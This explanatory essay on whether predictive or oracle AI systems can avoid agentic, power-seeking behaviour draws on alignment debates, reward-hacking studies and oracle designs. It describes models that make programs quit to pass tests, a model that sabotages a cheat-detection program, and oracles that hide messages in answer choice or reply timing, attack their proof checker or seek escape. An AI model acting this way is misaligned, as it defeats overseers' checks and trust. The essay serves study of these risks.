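The planner in the example chooses calculations for their expected results. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, it is an agent with respect to its own thinking, since it would skip the tide table if the table were useless. But its score depends only on the quality of the recommendation and the amount of computation used, so making the driver obey would not raise it.

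The cost of computation could still give the system a reason to influence the world. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the same theory to language models, describes this cost as usually time or energy. More computing power would reduce the cost of every calculation. A planner that treats its hardware as fixed does not evaluate this option, but a system that could also choose its hardware would have a reason to acquire more computing power.

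### Are tools a special case of agents?

The writer Gwern thinks that choices of this kind give agents an advantage in intelligence, apart from their commercial appeal. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists many points at which a neural network, or the system that trains it, can choose what to do next:

| Stage | Possible choices |
|---|---|
| Answering a question | which parts of the input to examine, how long to compute, what to look up in memory |
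| Training | which examples to learn from, how much to adjust after an error |
| Collecting data | which new examples to request |
| Designing the network | how many layers to use, which other settings to try |
| Dealing with the outside world | which experiments to run |

Choosing tests well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose engineers want to know the load at which a type of cable snaps, and the answer lies between 0 and 1,000 kilograms. Finding it to the nearest kilogram takes roughly a thousand tests if they pick loads at random, but only ten if they always test the midpoint of the remaining range. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε) when the learner chooses its examples.

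The Go program AlphaGo is another example. It first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that never appeared in the human games.

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can choose to take no action except communicating, which is all a tool does, so it matches the tool when other actions are useless and can beat it when they help. The proof explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

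This is correct for the best possible agent and the best possible tool, but developers have to train a real system with limited data and computing power. Extra options make good behaviour harder to find. Gwern accepts that flexible systems are harder to build, can take far more computing power to train, and use some of their data to learn how to make the extra choices. The proof also assumes that the agent's score matches what its users want. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may act in exactly the cases where its users would have preferred it to do nothing.

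A tool could also make most of the choices in the table. Deciding where to look, how long to compute and which stored examples to study has no direct effect outside the computer. AlphaGo, for example, played against itself on simulated boards. Karnofsky's tool could do all of this and still leave its user to decide how to act. Requesting data and running experiments do affect the outside world, but a person or a fixed program could carry out the requests, with some loss of speed. Gwern's argument is therefore good evidence that a strong tool must direct its own thinking, but it doesn't show that the tool must favour some outcomes in the world over others.

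### A diagnosis by chosen questions

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO gets much of its information by asking for it. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system works step by step, as doctors do, and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases in a study published in *Science*. The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). MAI-DxO diagnosed about 83% correctly, compared with about 36% for physicians who were allowed to consult reference material.

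A single language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it as evidence comes in.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round, preferring those whose results would help to tell the candidates apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the current favourite.
- A fourth doctor watches costs and suggests cheaper tests that would be just as informative.
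- A fifth checks the work.

One patient had suffered for months from falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 without the five roles focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

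Dr. Test-Chooser, like the planner with the tide table, works on the principle that a test is worth ordering only if its result could change the diagnosis. GPT-5 could order tests too, so the advantage in this case came from choosing them better. The researchers found that GPT-5 and the older model o3 sometimes stuck to their first impression, which Dr. Challenger's role is meant to prevent. Much of the organised pursuit of a diagnosis therefore comes from written roles that people can read and change.

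The study supports Gwern's view that seeking information deliberately can make a system very capable, and it is compatible with Ngo's view because the system's goal ends with naming the disease. The patients were past cases, and MAI-DxO's lower spending on tests was estimated under simulated conditions, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes. Ordering a test in a simulation only retrieves information, whereas for a living patient it may mean a needle, a dose of radiation or a delay in treatment. 字母榜 reports that Microsoft plans to let real patients use the system directly at an American medical centre.

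### From finishing a proof to changing the world

A goal may concern only a problem, or it may concern the world, and its wording doesn't always make clear which. For example, a system with the goal of finishing a proof might score each candidate text only by whether it is a valid proof. Another system with the same goal might score its own actions by how much they raise the chance that a proof will exist by Friday. The second system has a reason to acquire more computers and to stop anyone from switching it off before then, just like the agent whose goal is to calculate the digits of π.

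Training could change a system's goal from one kind to the other if its reward depends on something it can influence, such as a checking program or a person's approval. The system would also have to discover that doing so increases its reward.

Reasoning models are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early example, R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded only for correct final answers and for using the required format. During training, its success rate on an American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

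Nobody had programmed R1-Zero to do this. It had learned to manage its own thinking because this led to more correct answers, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that training on hard problems produces general skills of search. But these skills may have been present before the reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both were given many attempts. The original predictors could already produce good chains of thought, and the training had mostly made these more common. This favours Ngo, although longer training than the study examined may add new abilities.

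Other experiments show how a model can pursue a goal by means outside the problem it was set. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was rewarded for passing automatic tests as it learned to program. It sometimes learned to make the program quit before the tests could fail. The developers wanted working code but rewarded a report that the tests had passed, and the model found an easier way to produce that report.

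In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught an Anthropic model about such cheats and then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to these tasks. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they repeated the training with prompts that described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

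The difference in wider behaviour between the two versions of the model depended on what the prompts implied about cheating. It is hard to explain by reasoning ability, because both versions learned the same cheats on the same tasks. Training on a narrow task therefore doesn't guarantee narrow goals, but developers can influence how far the goals spread.

### What an agent has to know

Achieving goals may require knowledge of the world without the reverse being true. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, a way to predict the results of its actions. Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which every state is reachable from every other and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state. It also assumes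 that, for every goal with up to *n* stages, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance possible.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time, after which the door closes again. Someone asks the robot to turn left or right and then press the button 100 times. It succeeds if it turns left and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than *k* times. A competent robot will turn right when *k* is 50 and left when *k* is 90. It will switch at about 70, so an observer can work out from its choices how often the button works, without inspecting its program.

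If the true probability is *P*, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals with 101 stages, and at most 0.007 for one that can handle 10,001. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

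Richens and colleagues proved, however, that the choices of an agent that aims only at the next state need not contain any information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their main theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to partially observable environments. It also shows that agents able to handle a much smaller set of goals must still contain a world model.

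The theorem does not show the converse, that a system with a world model must have goals. A tide table, for example, predicts the water level but has no goals. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles as essentially world models, and they stress that their proof does not cover how an agent uses its model. The theorem therefore does not rule out Ngo's position or LawZero's Predictor.

However, they also point out that an accurate world model can help achieve any well-defined objective once somebody adds a search over actions. The theorem may also be useful to people who want oracles, because developers could recover a world model from an agent they don't trust and use it to check the agent's plans.

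### Predictors that model agents

A model of human society has to represent people, and people pursue goals. A language model will predict the next line of a negotiation better if it can infer what each side wants. Gwern thought the worry that planning inside a tool might turn into action was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, proved very good at playing the part of agents.

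A system can predict what an agent will do without sharing the agent's goals, just as a historian can predict a general's orders without wanting to win the war. But when a language model predicts a written order, it writes that order, and software that executes the model's output will carry it out.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for a language model used purely as a predictor, which is asked what text would appear under certain conditions. For example, a user might ask for an excellent future paper on AI safety. But the most likely author of such a paper could be another AI, perhaps one with harmful aims, and an accurate predictor would then write what that AI would write.

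Suppose AIs write 1% of the papers in some field. Half of their papers would solve a certain problem, compared with one in a thousand human papers. The chance that an AI wrote a paper that solves it is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83.

Asking for a better paper can therefore change whom the model imitates. The researchers suggested asking for work that humans could plausibly have done, and describing a situation in which advanced AI did not exist. This approach limits how much the model can add to human ability, and it works only if the model predicts as though the description were true. A model with information about when powerful AI appeared may assign a low probability to a human author.

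The predictor itself might also contain an agent, whatever the user asks. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training searches for a model that scores well, and the model it finds may itself work by searching for options that score well by its own measure. They called such a model a mesa-optimiser, or inner optimiser. The usual comparison is with natural selection, which favoured people who had many descendants, but the people it produced had goals of their own and invented contraception.

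For example, suppose a model is trained to solve mazes in which a green sign always hangs over the exit. It will score the same whether it learns to look for exits or for green signs. The difference appears only when someone moves the sign. A model that learned to look for signs will then navigate skilfully to the sign instead of the exit.

The researchers expected inner optimisers to be more likely when a model must handle many different situations but is too small to store a separate answer for each, because a general search procedure is a compact solution. They are less likely when the model has little time to compute each answer, since searching takes time. A strong general predictor has to handle a huge variety of questions, which favours search, but it could search for good explanations of the data without searching for ways to change the world. LawZero's reply that a hidden goal would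 have to cause coordinated errors, which training penalises, also applies here.

The most extreme version of the worry concerns an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. Such a predictor could use the universal prior, AIXI's rule for weighting possible programs. A program *k* bits long gets a weight of about 2<sup>−k</sup>, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest.

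In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be malign. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in them. These beings could work out that somebody elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their program's output match that person's data perfectly for years, so that the program keeps its weight, and switch to a false prediction when that would serve their aims. Agents inside the predictor's hypotheses would then choose some of its predictions, even though the predictor would have no goals of its own.

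The argument works only if the program that simulates the beings is shorter than the ordinary explanation of the data, or about as long. This is possible because the beings could decide for themselves which data to imitate, so the program would not have to specify it, but nobody has shown that this happens. A predictor that uses the universal prior also has a mathematical limit on its total error, as long as some program describes the true source of the data, but a rare error could still come at the worst moment. No real computer can calculate the universal prior, and today's neural networks are far too small to simulate a civilisation. A more immediate problem with these networks is that they imitate agents that already appear in their training text.

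## Why a plan can do harm when its author never acts

Even if a system can reason without favouring any outcome, people will ask it for plans and carry some of them out. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo expected AIs to be less dangerous when "solving intellectual problems" than when "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky replied, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." He saw no obvious difference between an AI sending a laboratory the DNA sequence for a dangerous molecular machine it had designed and a person retyping that sequence into an email.

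To separate the danger from any motive, Yudkowsky described a faulty time machine that has no mind or desires but outputs whatever instructions will in fact lead to the most paper clips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paper clips, its instructions may cause their deaths. He thinks the danger comes from the power of the search, regardless of what performs it.

Ngo then suggested a planner that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and writes a plan for that situation without trying to change its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". A user could describe the real world to it, and the plan would then work there. Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the planner would only describe a plan, whereas an agent would carry it out. Yudkowsky accepted this difference but said that one line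 of code could remove it, as in Karnofsky's program.

### The plan-space argument

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, put the argument in terms of all the plans that could exist. The LessWrong writer Raemon reconstructed their conversation in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. They imagine asking an honest oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The argument has four premises:

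1. The number of possible plans is enormous, and nearly all of them fail.
2. Most of the plans that work involve gathering resources and influence, because these help with almost any difficult task.
3. Most ways of gathering them harm things that people value, because human values are complicated and a plan can violate them in many ways.
4. A search for a plan that works has no reason to prefer the few harmless ones.

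This kind of search will therefore usually return a harmful plan, even if no part of the oracle has harm as a goal. One such plan might cure cancer by taking control of the world's hospitals and experimenting on patients without their consent.

Rob Bensinger made a similar argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagined picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, then pressing a button to carry it out. He thought this would very probably kill everyone.

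### Do most successful plans gather power?

Most possible plans clearly fail, but whether the successful ones gather power depends on what form a plan can take. A commenter on the dialogue compared two ways of treating cancer. If the answer has to be a chemical mixture for injection, ordinary drugs probably make up far more of the successful answers than mixtures containing tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure, because the robots would need a huge number of parts to work together. If the answer is instead a computer program that runs on a server, the program can't treat anyone until it has gained some influence over hospitals or laboratories, and gaining more is then a much smaller step.

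A claim about "most" plans also depends on how they are counted. Bensinger weights plans by their length. Suppose each additional bit halves a plan's weight, as in the universal prior, and plans that seize power are typically 20 bits longer than harmless ones. A plan that seizes power then has about a millionth of the weight of a harmless one, so there would have to be about a million times as many such plans for the two kinds to be equally likely. However, a plan can be short because it leaves the work to something else. "Build a powerful agent and tell it to cure cancer" is much shorter than a list of everything the agent would do, which favours Wentworth's side.

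People are a puzzling exception to the premise about human values. They search for plans too, and nobody can write down everything they value, yet most people's plans don't end in disaster. Another commenter suggested that this is partly because people's goals change as they act. Someone looking for a new job may want something quite different by the time she finds one. An oracle that turns a fixed question into a finished plan can't adjust in this way, so the commenter accepted that the argument might work against oracles.

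### Which plans a system would choose

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on why agents seek power, objects to the idea that plans are dangerous regardless of what produces them. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he argues that any claim about "most" successful plans assumes some way of choosing among them. The system's design and training determine which of the plans that would work it returns.

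Turner uses "alignment tax" to mean how much the chance of success falls when a system considers only safe plans. Suppose the best plan for curing a cancer has an 80% chance of success but involves secretly testing drugs on patients, while the best harmless plan has a 70% chance, so the tax is ten percentage points. A system that always picks the plan most likely to work will choose the secret tests, but one that rejects deception, or stops at the first harmless plan with at least a 60% chance, will avoid them. If no harmless plan could work, the task itself would be the problem, but Bensinger doesn't claim that copying a brain is such a task.

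A commenter on Turner's essay replied that a claim about all possibilities can still be a good guide to what happens in practice. Suppose two equal containers of gas are connected by an open door. When someone closes the door, one side will almost never hold more than 55% of the particles, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked every particle could in principle produce a split that uneven, but a person just closing the door won't. Likewise, it may be possible to build a system that favours harmless plans even if current training methods don't produce one. Turner accepts a weaker form of Wentworth's argument as a reasonable conjecture. In this form, training a system very hard for success may by default make it choose dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

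Because today's language models learn from human writing, they don't choose plans at random, but they don't choose exactly as people do either. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas behind 11,683 published papers with the ideas nine language models produced when given the earlier work each paper built on. A need to connect separate areas of research motivated 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Even for the closest model, more than a third of the ideas would have needed a different kind of motivation to match the human mix of motivations.

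The models' ideas were therefore narrower than human ones. This is evidence against treating a model's answer as a random draw from all possible ideas, but Chen and colleagues neither measured whether the ideas were harmful nor trained the models to find whatever plan worked best.

Such training could lead a model to produce plans unlike those people would choose. Developers often try to prevent this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a system departs from a model of human behaviour. If the system always chooses one plan, the penalty is proportional to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model of human behaviour assigns to that plan. For a plan that people would never choose, *p* should be zero and the penalty infinite. But examples of human behaviour can't establish that people would never choose a plan, so a model trained only on examples may give it a small probability.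 If that probability is one in a million, −ln *p* is only 13.8, and a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes the usual penalty as a rule against doing anything the system knows a person would never do. It proposes a more cautious rule, "Don't do anything I might never do", under which the system asks a person for help when unsure. If set cautiously enough, this rule limits the system at least as strongly as a penalty based on the trusted person's real behaviour would, but somebody may have to remain available to help.

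### Reading the plan first

One reply to Wentworth is that people can read the oracle's plans and reject the harmful ones. How well this works depends on how common harmful plans are.

Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers catch 95% of the harmful plans but also reject 5% of the good ones. In 10,000 requests, about 10 plans will be harmful, and on average 0.5 will get through. The chance that at least one gets through is about 39%. The reviewers will also reject about 500 good plans, so roughly 98% of their rejections will be mistakes. These error rates may be acceptable for travel plans, but not if one harmful plan could start a pandemic.

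If Wentworth is right about hard tasks, the proportions may be closer to the reverse:

| In 10,000 plans | 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 999 in 1,000 are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans approved | 0.5 | 499.5 |
| Good plans approved | 9,490.5 | 9.5 |
| Share of approved plans that are harmful | 0.005% | 98% |

More reviews would help if their mistakes were independent. After four independent reviews, an average of 0.06 of the 9,990 harmful plans in the last column would remain, along with about eight of the ten good plans. But if all the reviewers overlook the same kind of harm, a fourth review won't catch it. In the comments on the dialogue, one person pointed out that combining checks can bring the error rate far below that of any single check. Another replied that the checks are not independent, and that complicated plans may need many more kinds of check.

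The number of plans to read is also a problem, though one commenter thought it mattered less than Wentworth suggested. Each yes-or-no distinction can halve the number of candidates, so finding one good plan in 100 takes about 7 distinctions, and finding one in ten billion takes only about 33. Developers could train a model to imitate the reviewers' judgments and then use that model to train the planner.

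The reply was that the training needs some good plans to learn from. If each plan takes ten hours to judge and one in 100 million is good, finding the first good one would take about 100,000 years. The original commenter answered that reviewers can also say which of two bad plans is better. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one. Comparing plans makes the search much more practical, but it rewards the planner for plans that look good to reviewers, the same kind of pressure that makes chatbots sycophantic.

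### Missing drawbacks and untested steps

A reviewer can also approve a harmful plan because nobody thought to ask about the harm. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for the design of a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, and he publishes it, but the generator can also easily be turned into a bomb. The model didn't lie or try to cause harm, and it would have told him about the danger if he had asked.

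A commenter objected that the story is about a dangerous technology becoming widely available, rather than an AI with the wrong goals. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who was relying on the review. Another pointed out that people have gradually become better at using dangerous tools and could learn to use AI more carefully too. Wentworth preferred to build the safeguard into the system, like a table saw that stops when it touches skin. A designer has to solve such a problem only once, whereas users have to avoid the mistake every time.

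Learning from accidents also requires being able to recover from them, and nobody can withdraw a published bomb design. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *AGI Ruin*. He does not claim that any of the problems he describes would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Experts can misjudge even an ordinary plan before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned research idea, spending an average of 103 hours on it. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Other experts had already rated the ideas on paper, and a new group rated the finished projects without being told where the ideas came from.

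Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After the experiments, the AI ideas fell to 4.1 while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The final difference was not statistically significant when each project counted once, but the AI ideas' larger drop was. Si and colleagues used a model that is now old, and their reviewers judged quality rather than danger. But reviewers who only read the AI plans overrated them, and finding this out took about a hundred hours of work per plan. Reviewers can't test a dangerous plan by trying it, because the review is supposed to prevent that.

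### What an oracle can return for a hard task

Some plans may be impossible to write out in advance. Suppose a research project needs 12 experiments, each with ten possible results, and each result affects what to do next. A complete plan would need a trillion branches. It would also have to explain how to revise the underlying theory after surprising results that may never occur. In a comment on the dialogue, Soares argued that an oracle asked to do something like this can return only four things:

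- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of time or memory.
- It returns a plan to run a reasoning system that will decide what to do as results come in.
- It asks to see each new result and recommends only the next step, which people may not understand.

An oracle that gives either of the first two answers is useless for the task. If it recommends running a reasoning system, people have to make that system safe, which was the original problem. If it recommends that people consult it at every step, it controls the project, much like the oracle whose answers control a car's steering wheel.

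Commenters tested this on chess by asking whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. A list of moves works only if Carlsen gives the expected replies. One commenter calculated that if each step in a 40-move line were 98% predictable, the whole line would go as expected only 45% of the time. Real games are less predictable, and the commenter estimated that the expected sequence in one standard opening had only about a 20% chance of lasting six moves. The person who suggested this approach agreed that it wouldn't work. A book of general principles might still help a beginner, and Soares accepted that some chess plans could be shortened without including a full reasoning system.

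Other tasks, such as finding a proof, a molecule or a circuit design, avoid the problem because the finished answer doesn't have to react to anything. One commenter imagined using unlimited computing power to find the smallest arrangement of atoms that works as a simple logic gate, by simulating every arrangement of up to 100 atoms. The arrangements are too small to contain a computer running an AI, and the simulation contains no people whom an arrangement could influence to score better. Soares thought a cure for cancer might also be possible without a reasoning system, perhaps through an enormous amount of fast trial and error, but he knew of no such simple plan for stopping others from building dangerous AI.

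His fourth answer also covers systems with very different risks. Microsoft's MAI-DxO requests new information at every step, but a doctor can understand a request for a vitamin C test and refuse it. An oracle has more influence when people consult it repeatedly, but they also have more chances to stop. Those chances help only if people can judge each step and have time to.

### From chess to taking over a country

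Ngo answered the plan-space argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The same argument leads to a clearly wrong conclusion for some of them.

| Task | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | clearly fails |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | very likely fails |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | probably fails |
| Found a billion-dollar company | open |
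| Cure cancer | open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | open |
| Take over the United States | open |
| Solve the alignment problem | open |
| Take over the galaxy | holds, at least for the sake of argument |

Chess programs beat grandmasters without gathering any power. Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis also looks reasonable now that AI has helped prove the hypothesis, in November 2026. He asked what makes curing cancer different. People need a lot of agency to do it, but this may only be because human brains are badly suited to the task, as they are to chess.

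Several commenters replied that a powerful enough planner would be dangerous even if its task were chess. One imagined an oracle advising a player to ask the grandmaster he is playing about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the player has learned of an affair, and loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system might do such things with almost any task, but he was asking about the first AI able to do each task well, which for chess was a harmless program.

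The oracle in the Madrid story can recommend any words or actions, whereas a chess program can choose only legal moves. The same task can therefore be safe or dangerous depending on which answers the program searches through. The task's difficulty also matters, but less directly. Yudkowsky pointed out that he could easily write a safe program that outputs "Hey Richard, go save the world!" But that plan is useless, and to produce a useful one, the program would have to work out a great deal about the world.

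One commenter suggested that danger increases with both a task's difficulty and its connection to the outside world. Ngo found this plausible but asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at half or twice that level, and nobody gave a measured threshold. Another commenter proposed comparing the direct route to a solution with the detour of first acquiring more resources, since a system that can already solve a problem with what it has gains little from the detour. Taking over a country has no harmless direct route, because the task itself is to gain power over people. Founding a company in a competitive industry requires outwitting rivals, and one commenter thought it a small step from there to outwitting people in general.

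How strongly the plan-space argument applies to curing cancer depends on what answers the system may give. A system that may answer only with a molecule, and is scored on a simulated tumour, is close to the chess program. If someone instead asks the system for whatever would end cancer soonest, the possible answers include changes to laws, hospitals and governments, and the argument is much harder to dismiss.

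## Answers that can be checked without trusting the system

Reviewers can miss the harm in an oracle's plan, especially when the plan is complicated. For some questions, a short, simple program can check the answer instead. If the program accepts an answer, the answer is correct. This is probably the strongest case for separating thinking from acting, because the check doesn't depend on how or why the oracle produced the answer.

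Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A simple way to find them is to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The 23rd division, by 83, is the first to leave no remainder, and it gives 97. Anyone who receives the answer "83 and 97" can check it with one multiplication.

Adding two digits to a number makes searching for its factors by trying each prime in turn take roughly ten times as long, but barely slows checking the answer by multiplication. A computer can multiply two 125-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, since the method taught in school needs only 15,625 small multiplications (125 × 125). Recovering the primes from their product by trying every smaller prime would take more than 10<sup>120</sup> divisions. Much faster methods exist, but they are still vastly slower than the check.

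Proofs work in a similar way. To show that two even numbers always have an even sum, write them as 2*m* and 2*n*. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. A program can confirm each step using a few rules of algebra, without having to find the idea of factoring out the 2. With ten possible moves at each step, a blind search for a 30-step proof might have to try 10<sup>30</sup> sequences, while a checker only has to check 30 steps.

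However, an oracle could still influence the reader by choosing among correct answers. A theorem usually has many correct proofs, and the oracle could pick one for the effect of its wording. The factoring question has only one correct answer if the smaller number has to come first, so the oracle can't hide a message in it.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed limiting this freedom directly with a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick an answer from a fixed list *L* that its designers believe to be safe. As with the counterfactual oracle, they assume the system is an agent that wants to escape and that some message would persuade people to release it. The design works if no such message is on the list.

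For example, the list might contain five companies, and the question might be which company's shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, the oracle receives the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the rank of the one it chose. The best company earns it 1, the second-best 0.75 and the worst 0. A program can calculate this from share prices. The episode then ends, and nothing that happens later affects the reward.

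People can also judge the answer themselves. If the question is which research project to fund, they could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice seems to have gone. The oracle might earn a higher reward by picking a project that the judges will like, but it can't write anything to persuade them.

People read the answer before the oracle earns its reward, so performative effects return and the answer can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the five companies' shares would rise by 9%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0% if the oracle said nothing. If naming a company adds three percentage points to its rise, only the first company can rise the most. If it adds six, the oracle can also earn the full reward by naming the second company, which then rises by 10%. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend questions that are "top answer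 preserving", meaning that the oracle's answer does not change which answer is best.

An answer chosen from a list of *N* options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice from 32 options carries at most 5. A DNA sequence of 1,000 letters takes 2,000 bits to write down, since each letter is one of four. A 5-bit answer therefore can't contain a new design for a dangerous molecule or a long persuasive argument, though it could point to one of 32 designs that people already have.

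The limit does not restrict what people do with the answer. One bit is enough to tell a regulator to close a bank. Short answers also add up, and five bits a day for a year can encode a 228-character text message. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore insist that the oracle maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it might spread a dangerous message over many answers that each look harmless.

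Two oracles that each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer can together produce any of 1,024 combinations, although the designers have judged only 32 short messages to be safe. Armstrong and O'Rorke allow splitting an answer this way only if people can check and reward one half before asking for the other.

The oracle can also send information through signals that are not on the list. If it can choose which second of an hour to reply in, the timing alone can carry up to 11.8 bits, more than twice as much as a 5-bit answer. Designers can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

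### The set-theory oracle

Yudkowsky described a thought experiment on Arbital, a website that explained difficult ideas. People give a powerful AI a theorem written in the language of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a system of axioms from which almost all ordinary mathematics follows. The AI writes a proof, and a simple trusted program checks it. People learn only whether the program accepted the proof, which is one bit of information per theorem, and they can rely on a yes.

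A "no" is much less informative, because the theorem may have no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one or withheld it. The AI could also target the checking program, which has to read whatever the AI writes. If the AI found a bug in the program, it could get a false theorem accepted.

Yudkowsky thought people might be able to build such an oracle safely, but he couldn't see how to save the world with it. He made a similar complaint in his 2021 debate with Ngo. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. In that case, he thought a plausible plan would be to train a system on mathematics through self-play until it could find the proof using a huge store of shallow patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He conceded that this kind of superhuman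 theorem prover might not need to be agentic.

But the trade with aliens is hypothetical, and Yudkowsky didn't think such a prover would help much with making later AI systems safe. He also said that if theorems alone could save the world, without anyone having to explain them to people, this would immediately become the obvious line of research. Ngo had in mind a more capable system that understood mathematics, and perhaps other sciences, more deeply than humans do.

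### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, an AI helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to the hypothesis, the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) are all on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out, so the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

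Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of code and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no paper. Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called this number a joke, and the real length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

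The code is in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that a small trusted program called the kernel checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the proofs themselves. Even if the AI that writes a proof is unreliable or hostile, the kernel should reject any attempted proof of a false theorem.

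Alpöge guided the work closely. According to a Quanta Magazine report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, he had months of repeated exchanges with Claude, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. By his own account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the plan of combining two ideas and found a promising setting for them, but then Claude "far outpaced" him.

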